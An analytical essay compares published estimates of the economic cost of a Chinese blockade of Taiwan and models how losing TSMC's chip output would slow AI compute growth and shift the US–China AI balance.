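The confidential report that Mickle describes gives a much higher figure for the United States. The consulting firm McKinsey wrote it in 2022 for the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, after White House officials urged the industry to study the risk. McKinsey estimated that if companies couldn't get chips from Taiwan, US output would fall by 11%, or $2.5 trillion, and China's by 16%, or $2.8 trillion.

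Bloomberg's blockade scenario is the closest comparison, and in it the United States loses only 3.2%. Nobody outside the industry can fully explain the gap, because the association has not published the report. Part of the gap may arise because McKinsey linked Taiwan to roughly $10 trillion of the world's GDP, whereas Bloomberg Economics counts almost $6 trillion in all the industries that use chips directly, wherever the chips come from. McKinsey may also have assumed that most products that need a Taiwanese chip could not be made without it, which would put its estimate nearer to Bloomberg's worst case.

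At the low end, the Institute for Economics & Peace, an Australian think tank, estimates that a blockade would cost $2.7 trillion in the first year, or 2.8% of world output, about half of Bloomberg's figure. The institute first gave this estimate in its 2023 Global Peace Index. According to the Taipei Times (2023), the estimate covers lower investment and consumption, volatile markets, less trade, and lower output in industries that need chips.

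The two estimates differ most on who would bear the loss. The institute expects China and Taiwan to lose $1.6 trillion and everyone else about $1.1 trillion. Bloomberg's figures imply that the United States alone would lose nearly $1 trillion. The institute must therefore be assuming that the rest of the world would cope far better without Taiwan's chips than Bloomberg assumes, which is hard to believe after the 2021 chip shortage.

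However, its estimate that a blockade would shrink Taiwan's economy by nearly 40% looks more realistic than Bloomberg's 12.5%. Taiwan ran short of fuel quickly in the CSIS blockade game, so it could hardly keep seven-eighths of its economy going for a year.

A 2016 RAND study estimated that a severe, year-long war in East Asia would reduce China's GDP by 25% to 35% and America's by 5% to 10%, according to the Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?* (2024). Bloomberg Economics' estimate for America is within RAND's range, but its estimate for China is less than half of RAND's lowest. Bloomberg assumes that neither side attacks the other's homeland, which lowers its estimate of China's loss. That restraint may not last, since it broke down in some of the free-play runs of the CSIS blockade game.

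### Trade at risk is not the same as lost GDP

Some of the figures that people quote alongside these estimates measure something else. In 2022 Rhodium Group found that a blockade would put "well over two trillion dollars" of economic activity at risk, and stressed that this was not an estimate of lost GDP. The total has three main parts:

- $1.6 trillion in yearly revenue of companies that need Taiwanese chips
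- $565 billion of Taiwan's other trade
- $270 billion of Chinese trade that would lose its financing as banks pulled back

Rhodium got its $1.6 trillion by multiplying each industry's revenue by the share of its chips that comes from TSMC, which is much the same proportional assumption as Bloomberg's. Revenue is larger than contribution to GDP, because the price of a laptop includes parts that the laptop maker bought from other companies. But Rhodium left out sanctions, military escalation and the knock-on effects on other industries, and it called its total a floor. A GDP estimate that included all of these could easily be higher than $2 trillion, so Rhodium's estimate doesn't contradict Bloomberg's $5.9 trillion for a blockade.

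The value of trade through the Taiwan Strait is an even worse measure of loss. CSIS's *Troubled Straits*, published in July 2026, estimates that goods worth more than $2.4 trillion passed through the strait in 2024, about 21% of the world's seaborne trade. The strait carried a third of China's imports but only 3% to 4% of US trade. The study builds on the same shipping research that Bloomberg Economics used for its ports, so their trade figures are not independent.

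Most ships that use the strait are not going to Taiwan and could take another route. The detour would take longer and raise fuel and insurance costs, but the goods would still arrive. When ships began avoiding the Red Sea in 2023, the voyage from Europe to the Arabian Sea grew from 19 days to 34. Ships bound for China could go around Taiwan and pass through Japan's outlying islands, although in a war they might be stopped there too. A detour would not help goods going to or from Taiwan, because every route would start or end at a blockaded port.

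## What losing TSMC's output would do to AI

A cutoff would stop most of the flow of new AI chips, but the chips AI companies had already installed in their data centres would keep working. That puts them in a better position than carmakers, which soon stop making cars without new chips. AI companies could keep existing models online and go on training new ones, but they would lose the rapid growth in compute that has driven much of AI's progress.

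### How much growth a cutoff would remove

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures the stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents. It rates each chip by how many 8-bit operations it can perform per second relative to Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. In November 2026, Epoch AI put the latest year's growth at 2.6 times.

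Suppose the stock triples every year until a cutoff reduces annual additions to 10% of what they were in the last year before it. If the stock is 1 at the cutoff, it was a third a year earlier, so that last year added two-thirds. A tenth of that is about 0.067. Two years after the cutoff, the stock is 1 + 2 × 0.067, or about 1.13. Without the cutoff, it would have been 9.

| Yearly supply, compared with the last year before the cutoff | Stock after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
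|---|---|---|---|
| No cutoff, stock keeps tripling | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 100% | 1.67 | 2.33 | 3 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 10% | 1.07 | 1.13 | 1.2 |

Even if chipmakers kept producing as much as in the year before the cutoff but could not expand, the stock would take three years to triple. At the more recent growth rate of 2.6 times a year, a 90% cut in output would leave the stock at 1.12 times its starting size after two years, instead of 6.8 times.

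These figures probably understate the loss for AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. A cutoff would also stop improvements in chips' memory and in how fast chips communicate with each other. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in the latest year, partly because of those improvements.

### Getting more out of the existing chips

The amount of compute in use would keep growing for a while after a cutoff, because chips already sold take time to install. Epoch AI thinks only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. But some of the rest might be stuck in Taiwan, since Nvidia can count a chip as sold once a server maker has it, and many server makers are Taiwanese.

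The leading AI companies could also take over compute from other users. Epoch AI roughly estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab together probably used less than half. Much of the rest ran other systems, such as those that choose posts and adverts on social media.

If those five developers took everything, they would have a little more than twice as much compute. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, so doubling it would replace only six months of growth. One company that got all the world's compute would gain far more, but its rivals would have to shut down. There is also less to take over each year, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry as a whole.

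Better algorithms would help more over time, since they let companies train a better model on the same chips. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI development, attributes about half of past progress to algorithms and half to more compute. If that is right and work on algorithms continued at its normal speed, a two-year cutoff would set AI progress back by about one year.

The loss would probably be larger, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. AI now does part of this research, which could help during a cutoff, but it also uses a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. That growth could not continue for long with a fixed number of chips. A two-year cutoff might therefore delay AI progress by one to two years.

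### Broken chips and missing parts

Some of the installed chips would fail. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals and says people disagree about how long chips last. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for limiting AI development, puts a chip's typical life at only a few years. In the illustration, new supply adds about 6.7% to the stock each year, so the stock would shrink if more than that share failed annually. Failures might be rare at first, since nearly 90% of the compute would be in chips less than two years old. Companies would also keep old chips they would normally replace with more efficient ones.

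Samsung and Intel could make some replacement chips. Nvidia has used Samsung before, and Stratechery describes Intel as "at least in the ballpark" of TSMC. But Nvidia would first have to find capacity that other customers had not booked, though it can afford to outbid most phone and computer makers for it. It would then have to redesign its chips for the new process and get the production line to make enough working ones.

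But more processor dies would not be enough, because advanced packaging and memory were what limited AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI. TSMC's Arizona dies still go to Taiwan for packaging, so a cutoff would make the packaging shortage much worse. Other parts would also be missing. Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, published in September 2026.

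New American fabs would also need supplies from China. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* that more than 5% of the equipment and materials supplied to US chipmakers comes from China. China has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires. A Chinese export ban would therefore slow the building of replacement fabs when they were most needed.

The crash in AI investment that Bloomberg Economics warns of would do most of its damage later, when someone had to pay for new fabs and then for the chips they made. Investors who had just lost heavily on AI might refuse. During the cutoff itself, a lack of money would matter less, because AI companies could not buy many chips anyway. Existing chips would become more valuable, however. The price of renting one rose by about 30% in early 2026, when supply was tight but had not been cut off.

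### A delay of months or of many years

Published estimates of how long the chip industry would take to recover vary widely. The forum essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites an estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a prediction that world production of microprocessors would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years".

The 20-month estimate looks too short for AI, because other chipmakers would have to match TSMC's output as well as its technology, and a single new fab takes two to three years to build. But 15 years looks too long. Fabs outside Taiwan have about 30% to 40% of the world's advanced logic capacity, so production would fall to the level of the early 2000s only if most of them stopped too. They depend on some Taiwanese materials, but replacing those should not take 15 years.

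RAND's estimate that replacing Taiwan's output would take two to five years is more plausible, though still optimistic. If half of AI progress comes from compute, a stoppage of that length would delay AI progress by one to two and a half years, and by up to twice that if work on algorithms also suffered badly. If a blockade ended after a few months with the fabs intact, the delay might be only a few months.

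How long losing TSMC would delay a given level of AI depends on how much more compute that level requires. If the existing stock of compute is enough, the delay might be very small, but a level that needs a hundred times more would have to wait for new fabs. The first case is more plausible in 2026 than it was a few years ago, now that AI contributes to research. By Epoch AI's count, 6% of new mathematics papers in August 2026 credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

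The forum essay's main complaint is that AI forecasters mostly ignore this risk. They tend to assume any war over Taiwan would be about AI, although China might attack for other reasons before its leaders take advanced AI seriously. The criticism is fair, because a forecast for the 2030s that assumes steady growth in compute should at least mention that a war could interrupt it.

### The United States would start far ahead of China

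*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, argues that an invasion would damage the West's ability to develop and use AI much more than China's, and might even give China a decisive advantage. The United States would lose more new chips, because it buys most of those made in Taiwan. But it would start with about seven times as much compute as China, according to Epoch AI's estimates of where AI chips have gone since 2022.

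China's own production of AI chips is small. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's main AI chip company, will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also puts the figure at 4%, falling to 2% in 2027, even on what it calls very aggressive assumptions about Huawei's capacity. Huawei is growing quickly, but Nvidia is growing faster. Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

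A cutoff would remove that disadvantage and could let China catch up. Nvidia chips make up over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*. Huawei therefore probably makes 2% to 3% of all new compute, or about 1.5% of the existing stock each year. If the United States got no new chips and China doubled its output every year, China's compute would rise from 10% of today's world total to 13% in the first year, 19% in the second, 31% in the third and 55% in the fourth. It would not pass the American 72% until the fifth year.

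This rough calculation leaves out China's smaller chipmakers, but its assumption of doubling every year is optimistic for China because Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese memory production to grow fast enough for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. The calculation also leaves out any chips the United States would get from Intel, Samsung or TSMC's Arizona plants.

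China would lose chips too. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's AI compute. Huawei also ordered the processor dies for its Ascend 910C from TSMC through intermediaries, as *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* describes, and imported the memory. But China has less to lose than it once did, because Nvidia's legal sales there have collapsed.

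Epoch AI also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. That estimate covers the whole economy, including the many Chinese factories that put foreign chips into phones and other goods, so it doesn't mean that Chinese AI would suffer 2.7 times as much.

### A model in which China catches up

*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, a much more alarming 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, simulates a race between two fictional companies from *AI 2027*, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent. In the simulation, an invasion in March or November 2026 cuts the supply of new American chips by a factor of 12 to 18. Washington may respond by giving OpenBrain its rivals' compute, which multiplies OpenBrain's total by 2.5.

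The post uses two assumptions about how compute affects progress. The first is that progress depends on the square root of compute, so quadrupling compute doubles the speed of progress. OpenBrain then stays ahead unless China steals one of its models. If China does, OpenBrain leads by three months after an invasion in March 2026 and by eight months after one in November. The second assumption is that progress is proportional to compute, as it might be once AI does most of the research. Under this assumption, the two companies have done equal amounts of computing by late 2028 if the invasion happens in November.

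Both invasion dates have now passed. A more serious problem is that the model cuts off OpenBrain's new chips but lets DeepCent's compute keep growing fivefold a year, even though both countries would have only domestic chips under the post's assumptions. OpenBrain has about five times as much compute as DeepCent at the time of the November invasion, so DeepCent catches up in little more than a year. Chinese chipmakers could not make nearly enough chips for that growth. With realistic Chinese production, the United States would probably keep its lead in compute for several years.

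However, Chinese models are generally only months behind American ones despite the large gap in compute, so a lead in compute does not necessarily bring an equally large lead in AI. If American companies had to stop scaling up, Chinese ones might catch up by copying their methods, even with far fewer chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* may therefore be right that an invasion would help China relative to the United States, but a decisive Chinese advantage seems unlikely in the first few years.

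The Institute for Economics & Peace expects the United States, the EU, South Korea and Japan to recover best in the longer run. It says on its website, Vision of Humanity, that together they could emerge stronger if they overcome shortages of skilled workers, while China would struggle because it lags in advanced chipmaking. According to the forum essay, China might still gain if Washington agreed to loosen export controls or allow Chinese access to TSMC's technology as part of a deal to end a crisis.

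### Does AI make TSMC a shield or a target?

The "silicon shield" is the idea that Taiwan's chips protect the island because China and the United States would both lose too much if a war stopped production. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, thinks AI could instead make the chips a reason for China to attack. If AI gave the United States alone an unassailable military advantage, he argues, China's best strategy would be to take TSMC "off of the board". China could destroy the fabs with missiles, without invading.

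Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, add that China may have limited time to set back American AI by destroying Taiwan's fabs. They doubt that the United States can become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. After that, losing the fabs would do less harm, so a China that feared falling permanently behind would have a reason to act early. They still expect politics to matter more to Beijing than AI. They also point to China's weak economy, doubts about its military and the possibility that its leaders consider talk of human-level AI overblown.

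Destroying TSMC's fabs would leave American companies with all the chips they already had, which weakens China's case for an attack. If Chinese leaders thought the United States was a year away from a decisive advantage, an attack might come too late to prevent it. If they thought it was 15 years away, they could build up their own chip industry instead. An attack makes most sense if they expect the United States to gain that advantage in perhaps three to ten years, and even then they would have to accept a war, the loss of smuggled chips and a severe blow to China's trade.

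The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that China wants Taiwan for its chips. Beijing wanted unification long before large language models existed. Its regulators are also considering banning Chinese companies from using foreign foundries such as TSMC, which would make little sense if China aimed to seize TSMC's capacity. But this shows only that China may not want to own the fabs, and if it no longer needed TSMC, it would lose less by destroying them.

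*The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) defends a version of the "silicon shield" argument. It argues that dependence on irreplaceable goods deters war more than the volume of trade does. Russia could find other buyers for its oil and gas after invading Ukraine, and a conqueror can still use a captured oil field. A captured TSMC fab would be much less useful, because it needs lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, along with Japanese chemicals and American design software, none of which China controls.

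This is a good argument against invading Taiwan to take over its fabs, but a much weaker one against destroying them, because China would not need ASML's help for that. The deterrent also depends on China having something to lose. Pham and Scholten discuss an older theory that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue, and American export controls have given China good reason to expect that it won't. Thornhill (2026) suggests in *The chips chokehold that could end the investment boom* that, because of the controls, China may now lose less by disrupting the American chip supply.

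Thompson wants to make China dependent on TSMC again by letting it buy Nvidia chips and letting Huawei use TSMC, while banning sales of chipmaking equipment to Chinese fabs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson's plan would certainly give China more compute, but it may not restore China's dependence if Beijing bans its companies from using TSMC.

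AI also affects how willing the United States is to defend Taiwan. The Stimson Center thinks that heavy investment in AI chips by American and Taiwanese companies could strengthen Taiwan's silicon shield by tying American interests more closely to the island. Goldstein (2026) fears those ties, and argues in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* that protecting TSMC's fabs cannot justify a war with a nuclear-armed China. TSMC's American plants may eventually weaken the ties. Once those plants can make and package enough AI chips without Taiwan, the United States will have less reason to fight for the fabs there, and China will have less reason to destroy them.
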